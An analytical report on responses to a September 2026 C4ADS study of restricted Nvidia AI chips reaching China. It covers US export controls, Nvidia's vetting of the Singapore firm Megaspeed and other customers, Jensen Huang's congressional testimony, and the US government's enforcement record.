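# Responses to the September 2026 C4ADS report on restricted Nvidia chips reaching China

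## What C4ADS reported and who answered it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, but Chinese buyers have continued to obtain them. On September 9, 2026, C4ADS, a nonprofit research group in Washington, published *Covert Compute: How Advanced AI Chips Reach China*. *Covert Compute* describes three routes by which chips from the American company Nvidia likely end up there. Over the next three months, the US government blacklisted the largest company in the report, Nvidia's chief executive left and then returned, and Congress turned its attention to chip smuggling. No company, official or lawmaker seems to have answered the report by name, and the dates and documents suggest that these events had other causes. The best-known measures of November grew out of a two-year-old investigation and a scandal involving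 Nvidia's top leadership.

C4ADS, the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, works from records available to outsiders, such as government tenders, customs data and company registers. It has used them to trace the supply chains of Russian weapons. For a New York Times investigation in August 2024, its staff reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips, according to C4ADS's announcement at the time. *Covert Compute* applies much the same methods to more recent records.

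### How US controls on AI chips work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls, mainly through licensing. For certain goods, countries or customers, an exporter has to ask BIS for a license before shipping, and BIS can refuse. In October 2022 BIS extended this requirement to advanced computing chips bound for China. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. According to C4ADS's July 2026 fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the US government denies such licenses for China unless it has approved an exception.

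The definition of a restricted chip has kept changing since. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service background paper for members of Congress, describes the changes. Nvidia first made two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, by slowing the links between processors from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which put them under the threshold. BIS closed that gap in 2023 by judging chips by their total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, and BIS demanded a license for it in 2025. In August of that year, BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

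In January 2026 the Trump administration went further and began to allow some exports of the much stronger H200 chip case by case, as Baptista (2026) noted in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters story from November. Whether an Nvidia chip reached China legally therefore depends on the model, the buyer, and when it was exported.

The buyer matters because BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations. Exporting controlled goods to them requires a license, which BIS usually refuses. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, whose researchers work on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the list since 2001, and the January policy on the H200 did not lift that restriction. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, BIS lists only particular firms and named subsidiaries, so an unlisted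 company can buy on a listed one's behalf.

Diversion means moving a restricted chip to a buyer or country for which BIS did not authorize its export. One method is transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. C4ADS gave an example in 2024. A Vietnamese company appeared to be importing data center servers from Taiwan, marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and according to trade records it also sent similar hardware to a consignee in Beijing. The seller in Taiwan records a sale to a Vietnamese customer and need never deal with anyone in China. Trade records can show similar goods at both ends of a route, but without serial numbers they cannot establish that the servers in Beijing were the same machines.

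China does not forbid the sale or purchase of these chips, as Reuters noted in 2024, so public universities name the chip model in their tenders and researchers abroad can count them. But BIS, the US export control agency, has had trouble inspecting even licensed users in China. Exporters must look into any red flag (a sign that a sale may be headed for a forbidden user or use), but their liability depends on how much they knew about where the goods were going.

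### What C4ADS found

The purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes are the best documented part of *Covert Compute*. In contracts from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026, C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips, for which the buyers paid 11,942,350 yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 a chip. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. The buyers were in cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Kunming and Changchun, and C4ADS says most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

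Many of the chips took up only a line or two of a much larger order, and C4ADS describes them as hidden there. The buyers may not have been trying to hide them, because a hospital setting up an AI platform would order its network gear, storage and processors together. Either way, the contract looks to a US regulator like a purchase of hospital equipment.

C4ADS had already published the figure of 56 chips in its July fact sheet, along with a table of four examples, but the examples are weaker than that total suggests. Only one is an awarded contract for restricted AI chips that C4ADS identifies by model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded that contract, for four A100s, to a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Peking University's medical AI project bought an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server.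 The switch falls under export controls, but C4ADS lists no Nvidia GPU in the order. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards in a tender it had not yet awarded. The entry for Minzu University of China is a facial recognition server with no chip model listed. A reader of the fact sheet can therefore identify only four of the 56 chips. For several of the contracts, the footnote cites C4ADS's own data, which is available on request.

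Stronger support comes from journalists, who have found the same pattern in the same kind of record. Baptista drew on 26 Chinese procurement and corporate documents from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical had bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), and Shenzhen University had bought three H100s in September for 769,800 yuan. In March 2026 Baptista had reported that four Chinese universities, two of them with links to the People's Liberation Army, bought servers with restricted chips from the American maker Super Micro. C4ADS's claim that Chinese universities buy these chips is therefore well supported.

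When Reuters looked at similar tenders in 2024, it could not determine whether the resellers were selling chips they had bought before the United States tightened its rules. That explanation becomes less likely every year, and it cannot apply to the H200, which Nvidia had not announced when the controls began. But an H200 that turned up at a blacklisted university in October 2026 may have entered China lawfully under the January policy and then been passed on to the university. That would still be a diversion, but officials would need different means to stop it than they would to stop smuggling through Malaysia.

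C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At the price the universities paid, $268,000 buys about nine chips, or roughly one server, since a typical AI server holds eight. By the same rough estimate, the 50 shipments contained about 440 chips in total.

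Trade data probably also capture only the more careless part of this trade, because they show only goods that somebody described truthfully. A search for Nvidia GPUs will not find a crate that its sender declared as something else. In a December 2025 article on smuggling, Tom's Hardware listed misdeclared shipments and shell companies among the methods that US authorities had uncovered.

The remaining finding concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center firm that is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to earlier reports by Bloomberg and the New York Times. Its imports from 2022 to 2025 came to $4.6 billion. C4ADS searched corporate records for the firm's ultimate owners and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. This matters for export control because an invoice from a Singapore company doesn't show whether its owners are Chinese.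 However, C4ADS does not show that the imported chips went on to China, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly" understate the true volume of diverted chips. Its university records cover only about six months, and it counted a chip only where a document mentions one explicitly. It also argues that if some cases appear in public records, there must be more that don't. The short window and strict counting rule make the totals a minimum for the number of chips sold. The argument about public records is weaker because it gives no idea how much larger the real figure is. If some of the university chips entered China before BIS restricted them, however, the totals include purchases that were not diversion.

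C4ADS's recommendations focus much more on enforcement than on new bans. It wants BIS to work steadily with partner governments, especially in Southeast Asia, to identify and disrupt purchases through third parties. It also wants stricter checks on middlemen and verification after the sale that the chips are with an authorized user, a task its fact sheet assigns partly to chip producers. C4ADS notes that BIS already requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, so the gap is in how consistently that requirement is enforced. It also asks companies to treat compliance as a duty that continues after the sale.

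### Where the "billions" come from

The technology news site Tom's Hardware covered the report eight days after it came out. In the headline of *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, Ferreira (2026) put the value of the chips sold to China in the billions. That figure is worth checking against C4ADS's own numbers.

The university purchases come to $1.7 million and the shipments to $13.4 million, for a total of $15.1 million, or about 500 chips on the rough conversion above. The periods differ, and a chip from one of the 2025 shipments could also appear in a university contract, but neither point changes the scale. The total covers everything that C4ADS traced to a Chinese buyer or port, and it is about 0.3% of the $4.6 billion in imports that Megaspeed brought into Southeast Asia.

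So all of the billions have to come from Megaspeed. If "billions" means at least two billion, about 43% of the company's imports would have to be restricted chips that went on to China. C4ADS does not establish this for any share of the imports. It writes that chips "likely" reach Chinese users through the three pathways and that Megaspeed's owners "may" have ties to China, but in Ferreira's headline the chips "are sold", with no qualifier. The headline also describes Chinese firms as skirting "Trump's regulations", though the controls date from 2022 and C4ADS's shipment records begin in 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

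"Billions" may still be an accurate description of the trade. US prosecutors have charged three people associated with Super Micro with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, as Baptista reported in March 2026. If they prove it, that case alone would support the figure. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the total by simulation, relies on such indictments and on investigative reporting. But the "billions" figure refers to one company's imports, and C4ADS did not find that a smuggling network exported that much.

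### Who replied

As of early December 2026, there was no known public statement mentioning *Covert Compute* from Nvidia, the Commerce Department (including BIS) or any member of Congress. None was known from the governments of Singapore, Malaysia or China either, though this is less certain because an official there could have answered a local reporter without being noticed abroad. Ferreira's article could also contain a company comment that most searches would miss, because it is only available to paying subscribers.

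The silence is not very surprising. Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Baptista in November either, when he asked on behalf of an international news agency about a purchase by a university with military ties. Nvidia had also answered this type of evidence before. When Reuters asked the company about a batch of Chinese tenders in 2024, a representative replied that the products had been exported and widely available before the restrictions, that the tenders did not indicate any violation by Nvidia's partners, and that they were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide". Nvidia could easily repeat the point about quantity, since 56 chips are in question, but the point about dates would be harder to repeat for the reasons above.

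The closest things to official answers on Megaspeed, C4ADS's third subject, predate its report. The New York Times published an investigation of the company in October 2025, available in a copy from World Trade Scanner titled *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The Commerce Department told the newspaper that it did not comment on active enforcement matters and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Singapore's home affairs ministry declined to comment. Malaysia's trade ministry said that the country had recently strengthened its oversight of AI chip exports and was in regular contact with Washington. That same month Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, raised Megaspeed in a letter published by his office, asking who was helping the Chinese Communist Party get around American export law. By December 2025 Singapore's government had confirmed that it was investigating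 possible violations, according to Tom's Hardware.

After September 9 the one dated public reaction to the report itself is Ferreira's article of September 17. The other main events of the period, with their causes where someone has documented them, are these:

- November 11: Baptista reported Northwestern Polytechnical's purchase of H200s. The story rests on Reuters' own review of Chinese records.
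- By November 12: Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. ChinaTechNews gives the cause as his admission of extramarital affairs, one of them with Alice Huang, who had been chief executive of Megaspeed. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, suspect that chip smuggling had a part in it as well, and they cite their own production data for that, with no need of C4ADS's.
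- November 17: The Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement on their Megaspeed inquiry. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) dates the opening of the investigation to 2024, and the departments' request for Nvidia's sales records to May 2025.
- November 18: Three Republican committee chairmen had asked Huang to brief them on this day. Their stated concern, in Baptista's account, was his reported contact with an alleged Chinese intelligence operative.
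- November 19: CNN reported that at least six blacklisted Chinese universities had disclosed purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them within the last few months, according to the summary in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). This is C4ADS's subject exactly, but whether CNN used its work is unclear.
- November 23: BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, hours after Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang. BIS gave as its reason a "significant risk" of diversion. It did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.
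- November 30: Nvidia announced an expanded compliance program. It presented the program as a way to protect national security while working with Congress and the administration, and said it was applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who does not possess them.
- December 4: Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, discussed Huang's congressional hearing and the policies Washington had adopted since his ouster. They attributed the pressure to real concern in Congress about chip smuggling and Chinese access to computing power.

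Some of this overlaps with what C4ADS had asked for, but the report did not necessarily prompt it. Nvidia will now require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for a BIS audit. That is close to the post-sale verification C4ADS recommended. But Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. In the same announcement, it promises to "continue" its checks at customer sites, so this kind of verification began before C4ADS recommended it. The listing of Megaspeed is similar. Somebody at BIS may well have read C4ADS's work on the company's owners, but the investigation had been open for about two years by then, and American officials had already been inside Megaspeed's premises.

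## Nvidia's position and its duty to know its customers

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. By then he was defending only Nvidia's own conduct, saying it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That may well be true, but under US export law a company can also "know" something that it thought very likely or deliberately avoided finding out. Much of the dispute about Nvidia concerns this difference between what it believed and what it legally knew.

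### From "no evidence" to "regretfully"

Nvidia's denials in spring 2025 arose from a lobbying fight with Anthropic, an AI company that uses its hardware. Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, while Anthropic wanted the chips kept in the United States. Anthropic cited known smuggling cases, including one from 2023 in which Hong Kong customs officers found 70 graphics cards alongside 617 pounds of lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should not "tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics are somehow smuggled" in such ways, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China*. Customs authorities had released photographs and documents from the cases.

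Huang went further the same month, saying "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" in remarks that Fortune carried on May 17. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, then Nvidia's most advanced, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody was going to put one in a backpack. He also said that customers who wanted to keep buying from Nvidia "monitor themselves very carefully". Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, later quoted these words to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter of March 23, 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

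Neither reason was a good one. A heavy machine won't fit in a backpack, but smugglers can use freight companies, and the shipments that C4ADS found in trade data had gone through customs. In December 2026 TechSpot mentioned reports that a server with 72 Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data center. Nvidia's rack-sized Grace Blackwell system holds 72, so this was probably the kind of machine that Huang had thought too heavy to smuggle. Self-monitoring may work when a customer wants the chips for itself, but it doesn't work when the customer is a middleman who profits by reselling them.

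Banks and Warren argued that reporting available at the time contradicted Huang. They cited a Singaporean investigation into chip shipments, a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's GPU imports within a year, and Chinese engineers who arrived in Malaysia with hard drives. Only the investigation is much evidence of diversion. The import figures show only that chips entered Malaysia, and the engineers presumably brought their data there to use chips in Malaysia. Still, the investigation alone contradicts Huang's claim of "no evidence of any" diversion, and Nvidia had answered questions about Chinese procurement records in 2024.

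In May 2025, the month of Huang's remarks, US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, which US authorities have since confirmed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Yet when the New York Times published its investigation of Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia denied that the company had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The two positions are compatible, since a supplier may drop an uncooperative customer without believing it has ties to China. But the denial gave readers little reason to suspect that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier.

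In June 2026, Huang declined to testify before the Senate about Nvidia's sales to China and offered a tour of the company's headquarters instead, The Next Web reported.

In November Jensen Huang briefly lost his post over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he has acknowledged. Some US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, and China denies the accusation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). US authorities have also said they have no evidence that Chinese intelligence directed her to spy on Huang, according to ChinaTechNews' *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). Huang denies giving her sensitive or confidential information. He says he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and that the government never briefed him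 about her. After he resigned, President Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials give Nvidia's board assurances about his return, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The board then reinstated him, and an investor has since sued it for doing so.

The relationship matters for export control if it affected how Nvidia vetted or supplied Megaspeed. The public testimony so far contains no proof that it did. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official the executive was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she claimed. But the matter brought Huang to Congress, where lawmakers questioned him under oath on many other subjects as well.

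On December 1 Huang met privately with members of the House for more than 11 hours. He first told them that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Later that day he accepted that somebody had diverted chips there. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, thought it significant that Huang had stopped calling chip smuggling "fake news".

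Two days later, Huang repeated the admission in public before the Senate Banking Committee. He told the chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He called the supply chain "complicated and vast" and said that "along the path, there are sources of leakages". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) compares these remarks about the supply chain with what he said in May 2025.

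Warren had already said in her opening statement that Huang had "repeatedly lied" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). When she asked him about his old denials, he answered, "It was not a lie," and explained that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. At another point he said, "I made statements that were truthful," which Bell (2026) used to sum up the day in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. But his explanation covers only one customer, and in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. That claim was wrong when he made it. Whether it was a lie depends on what he had heard by mid-May 2025, and his testimony doesn't settle that.

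### Nvidia's case

Huang gives the best version of Nvidia's argument in his written testimony for the same hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He claims that Nvidia did not sell to anyone it believed was a smuggler, that no company can stop smuggling alone, and that the United States gains when the world builds on its technology.

On the first, he says he believes Nvidia has sold no restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips or would do so. He acknowledges that recent press reports raise further questions about the company and promises that Nvidia will keep investigating and cooperate with the government.

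The dates give him some support. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before BIS put it on the Entity List. BIS and the Justice Department had been investigating since 2024, and they can compel people to hand over records, which a chipmaker can't. The government did not declare a "significant risk" of diversion until November 2026, so it is hard to blame a supplier for failing to see that risk in 2023, when Megaspeed first applied to become a customer. However, Nvidia did not choose when to stop selling entirely on its own, because the investigators had already requested records by then.

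The second claim rests on how the chips reach users. Nvidia supplies processors, other companies build them into servers, and data centers buy the servers and rent them out. Ownership can change at every step. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told House investigators on December 2 that the products have no "inherent tracking mechanism". He said that nobody knows where all of Dell's laptops are, and that some of Toyota's trucks ended up with the Islamic State. The Super Micro case gives this argument some support. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers used shell companies and foreign front companies to hide the real users. If so, the scheme depended on deceiving companies higher in the supply chain, including Nvidia.

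The comparison with laptops is weaker. One Nvidia server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and buyers install them by the hundred in buildings with large power supplies, so they are much easier to find again than laptops. Nvidia also has more control over its supply chain than Toyota has over used trucks. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in late November Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its GPUs to four Southeast Asian countries. Such instructions can influence where a server first goes, though perhaps not where its owner sends it later.

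Huang's third claim is about what the law ought to be. He argues that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and when American buyers get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than buyers in any other country. He and other executives have argued that large exports keep foreign countries dependent on the United States. In December 2025 he applied this argument to China, telling reporters that the United States should offer "the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market". In his testimony a year later, he makes no such request. He describes the approach to China as a matter of earnest debate, and leaves policy to the government and compliance to Nvidia.

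The behavior of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, is some evidence against the dependence argument. A commentator quoted by Asia Times thinks Inspur's former American arm has helped it keep operating on Nvidia chips while it moves to Chinese ones and the domestic chipmakers catch up. But this is only one firm, and a refusal to sell might have sped up the same change. In any case, the dependence argument can only justify legal sales. Huang doesn't use it to excuse smuggling, and he writes that diversion "will not be tolerated".

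Nvidia made a related argument in its applications for export licenses. Warren asked whether the company had accurately described the risk of Chinese military access, and Huang replied that it had argued the Chinese military was unlikely to *depend* on American technology. That could be true even though Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, bought H200s in October. But officials reviewing a license application also have to consider who would use the chips, and a buyer can benefit from a chip without depending on it.

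### What counts as knowledge

US export rules define knowledge more broadly than everyday speech does. A person knows of a circumstance if they are certain of it, or if they have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Enforcement officials can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". Banks and Warren quoted the definition in their March letter.

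The definition matters most to a company in Nvidia's position because another provision forbids acting with knowledge of a violation, including by selling goods that somebody else will export illegally. If Nvidia lawfully sells chips to a firm in California or Singapore and a stranger later smuggles them into China, Nvidia has not itself made an illegal export. Its liability would depend largely on what it knew when it sold them.

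Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the regulations, a seller may ordinarily rely on what the customer says about where the goods are going. The seller has to inquire if there is a red flag, such as a customer with little or no business background, a customer who is reluctant to discuss how it will use the product, or an order that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business. If the answers leave the seller worried, it should either drop the deal or report what it has learned to BIS. C4ADS describes a wider duty to trace end users down the supply chain, but the general guidance calls for that only when something looks wrong.

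A seller might respond to such a system by arranging to see no red flags. BIS calls this "self-blinding", and its guidance gives the example of a company that has its salespeople steer customers away from discussing the final destination. Self-blinding does not protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor, which means it can punish the violation more severely. If ignorance were a complete defense, the exporter that asked the fewest questions would be the safest, and careful competitors would be at a disadvantage. Deliberately avoiding an answer also shows that the company had a fair idea what the answer was.

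Huang's main statement is narrower than this standard. He says he *believes* Nvidia did not sell to customers it *believed* were diverting chips. A company could meet that test even if its sales staff thought diversion quite likely and preferred not to ask. What employees knew also matters under the law, and a chief executive can only give his impression of that.

The knowledge standard is stricter than some of Nvidia's critics imply. A careless check is not willful avoidance, and facts discovered later don't count. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, repeatedly accused Huang of "willful blindness" to the importance of Nvidia's chips for US security, according to TechSpot. The phrase sounds like the legal test, but a court or BIS would want evidence about particular customers.

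### The vetting of Megaspeed

The best available evidence concerns Megaspeed. On December 7, the House committees released the transcript of Teter's interview. An aide told him that when Megaspeed applied to become a customer about three years earlier, it had no reported revenue, and its ownership had passed only days before to what looked like a shell company. Teter agreed that Nvidia's diligence process "did not find any red flags".

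How bad that is depends on what the reviewers knew. If they never learned of the change in ownership, the review was poor, but a poor review does not by itself amount to knowledge. If they read about the change and didn't pursue it, the case comes much closer to conscious disregard. According to The Straits Times, the lack of revenue and of a clear ownership structure raised no serious concerns. That fits the second possibility better, but Teter's quoted answers don't rule out the first.

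Megaspeed's lack of reported revenue in 2023 is a weak signal by itself. Many companies that rented out computing power were new that year, and missing revenue would not have worried investors who were following others into the AI boom. The shell company is harder to dismiss, because it hides who the customer is, which a seller needs to know. A seller's duty also continues after the first review. EconoTimes puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at more than 136,000 GPUs, and each large order gave Nvidia another occasion to ask where the company had found the money.

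In 2025 Nvidia came across a red flag and acted on it. Huang told the Senate that during inspections of Megaspeed's data centers "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Teter said that Megaspeed had refused access to its sites in Malaysia, and that he then had it put on Nvidia's internal "no-sell" list. The guidance recommends much the same, letting a seller either drop the deal or go to BIS. Nvidia's failure to tell the government about the decision was therefore not obviously a breach, though it looks bad now.

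Teter also said that he does not know "even today" of any diversion by Megaspeed, and that nobody had raised a concern about it. This is odd, because Nvidia dropped Megaspeed as a customer for hiding boxes. Presumably he meant that the concern was about access and that nobody had evidence of where the missing machines were. Under the legal definition, though, a customer's refusal to give access helps to show that the seller was aware of a high probability of diversion. Any later sale that Nvidia knew would end up with Megaspeed would be much harder to defend.

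Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cutoff, according to Stanciuc. The chips may have come from earlier orders, or from server makers that had already bought them, so the imports do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. The legal question is whether Nvidia knew that its partners were still supplying a customer it had refused to serve.

### The October reports and two customers in California

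Doubts about Nvidia's screening had reached the press before the leadership crisis. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported on October 2 that US officials had pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence over smuggling. It appeared three weeks after C4ADS published *Covert Compute*, though no connection between the two is known. Nvidia came closest to answering in Huang's December testimony, where he wrote that a global team of professionals works "to evaluate potential sales, conduct due diligence, and identify red flags". His statement describes a process but doesn't show whether it works. Teter's evidence about Megaspeed, given a day earlier, suggests that it failed in at least one very large case.

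On November 25, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners, based on ownership records that C4ADS examined at the broadcaster's request. Mishel Kondi, a senior analyst at C4ADS, called the findings "a wake-up call for accountability" that should lead every large technology company to work out where it is exposed.

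One of the two is RiCloud AI, a data center company in San Jose. Nvidia lists it as a "preferred partner", which brings priority access to advanced chips as well as software and technical support. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a college run by the Chinese military. RiCloud had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated.

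RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer, for $120 million. That is nearly 200 times Agencia's 2025 net income of $609,000. At the usual eight chips per server, the lease covers about 2,400 chips, more than 40 times the number that C4ADS counted in its Chinese university contracts. The chairman of Yuxing, RiCloud's parent company, has also become chairman of Agencia. Agencia says that it entered the data center business as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky.

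Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about the background checks it made before giving RiCloud its status. Its public filings record the transactions as sales to a US company, which is accurate but incomplete. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any wrongdoing, and CBS has not shown that any of the 300 servers reached China. Having a Chinese parent does not prove that a US company is smuggling, and an executive's old degree is weak evidence of where the servers went. But a ten-week-old company with a Chinese parent has very little business background, and an order from a whisky importer clearly does not fit the buyer's line of business. If Nvidia knew about the lease before it supplied the chips, the guidance required it to ask questions. Because Nvidia has not responded, it is unclear whether it knew about the lease or asked any questions.

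The other company, Aivres, is a much larger business, and Nvidia has known it for longer. It makes servers and holds "elite" status, the top tier of Nvidia's partner program. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023, and by August the American company appeared under its new name in an Inspur financial report. Aivres itself is not on the list. Deutscher calls it a subsidiary of Inspur, but the commentator in Asia Times says it no longer is one.

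Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records. About $3 billion of that was servers with Blackwell chips. The newspaper found that the servers went to Aolani and Megaspeed, two companies with operations in Malaysia that sell cloud services to the Chinese technology groups Alibaba and ByteDance. So Megaspeed could get Nvidia's chips from at least one supplier without buying from Nvidia. It is unclear whether Aivres supplied any of the $787 million in later imports.

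Nvidia has kept its partnership with Aivres and is not known to have responded otherwise. It could fairly argue that BIS has had more than three years to list Aivres and has not done so. Nvidia would have difficulty claiming it was unaware of the company's connection to Inspur, because Inspur's listing was public and the old name was on the product. It is unclear how much Nvidia knew about the customers Aivres was supplying.

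In both cases outsiders found the owners in corporate filings. Nvidia could have found them too, since it has more money than C4ADS and more leverage over its own customers. Being able to find them does not make Nvidia guilty under the knowledge standard, which requires that a company knew a fact or avoided learning it. But "no company alone can stop smuggling" is a poor answer to questions about vetting, because Nvidia can look up a customer's parent company without the government's help.

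2CRSi, an Nvidia partner and another server maker in the CBS investigation, took the second route in BIS's guidance. It disclosed in October that it had received a grand jury subpoena in connection with a client that "we ourselves had reported to the authorities".

### What Nvidia has changed

In his written testimony Huang listed several measures to strengthen compliance:

- a chief compliance officer, which is a new post
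- a vice president of global intelligence, also new
- a committee of the board for national security and export control oversight
- Fleet Intelligence, the tool for checking where chips are
- a chief security officer who will report directly to Huang

The compliance officer and the board committee fill an obvious gap. After hearing Nvidia's executives, Meeks said they gave the impression that no one there was in charge of export controls. Huang and Teter disagreed about when Huang learned of the Megaspeed decision. Teter said he told Huang "right away", and Huang said he was not immediately aware of it. With a named officer and a committee, at least somebody will have to answer for the next such decision. On a billion-dollar order, the power to block a sale over the sales department's objections would matter more than the officer's title, and Huang did not say whether the officer has that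 power.

The intelligence post could make some of Nvidia's sales riskier. Once its own analysts report that a customer probably has hidden Chinese owners, Nvidia can't plead ignorance about any later sale to that customer. So although a good intelligence team would help Nvidia avoid bad customers, the company will be tempted to keep the team small or away from the sales process. That would come close to the self-blinding that BIS warns about.

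Huang also committed Nvidia to sharing information with the government. In June 2025, sharing information would have meant telling BIS that the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia was keeping inspectors away from some of its boxes.

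## The Commerce and Justice departments' defense of their enforcement

BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so it did not need Nvidia to warn it about the company. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed the investigation in a joint statement on November 16. A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Commerce stopped work on the case after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted its agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then blamed Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed. The departments replied that the investigation was continuing under Justice's lead and that they had an "extremely strong track record" against chip smugglers. The investigation was continuing, but the track record is harder to judge because the departments supported it with two figures that they did not break down. They also did not mention the events that had caused the complaints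 about the Megaspeed case.

### Seventeen defendants

Under the Trump administration, according to the statement, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The departments named none of the cases. Four that Justice had already made public fit the description:

- In California, prosecutors accuse Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of sending hundreds of H100 chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025, some of them through Singapore and Malaysia. The two were facing trial, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*.
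- In November 2025, federal agents arrested four men in Florida, Alabama and California. The indictment alleges that they shipped 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that law enforcement stopped two more shipments containing H100s and H200s.
- In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a smuggling ring dealing in H100s and H200s worth $160 million.
- In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro.

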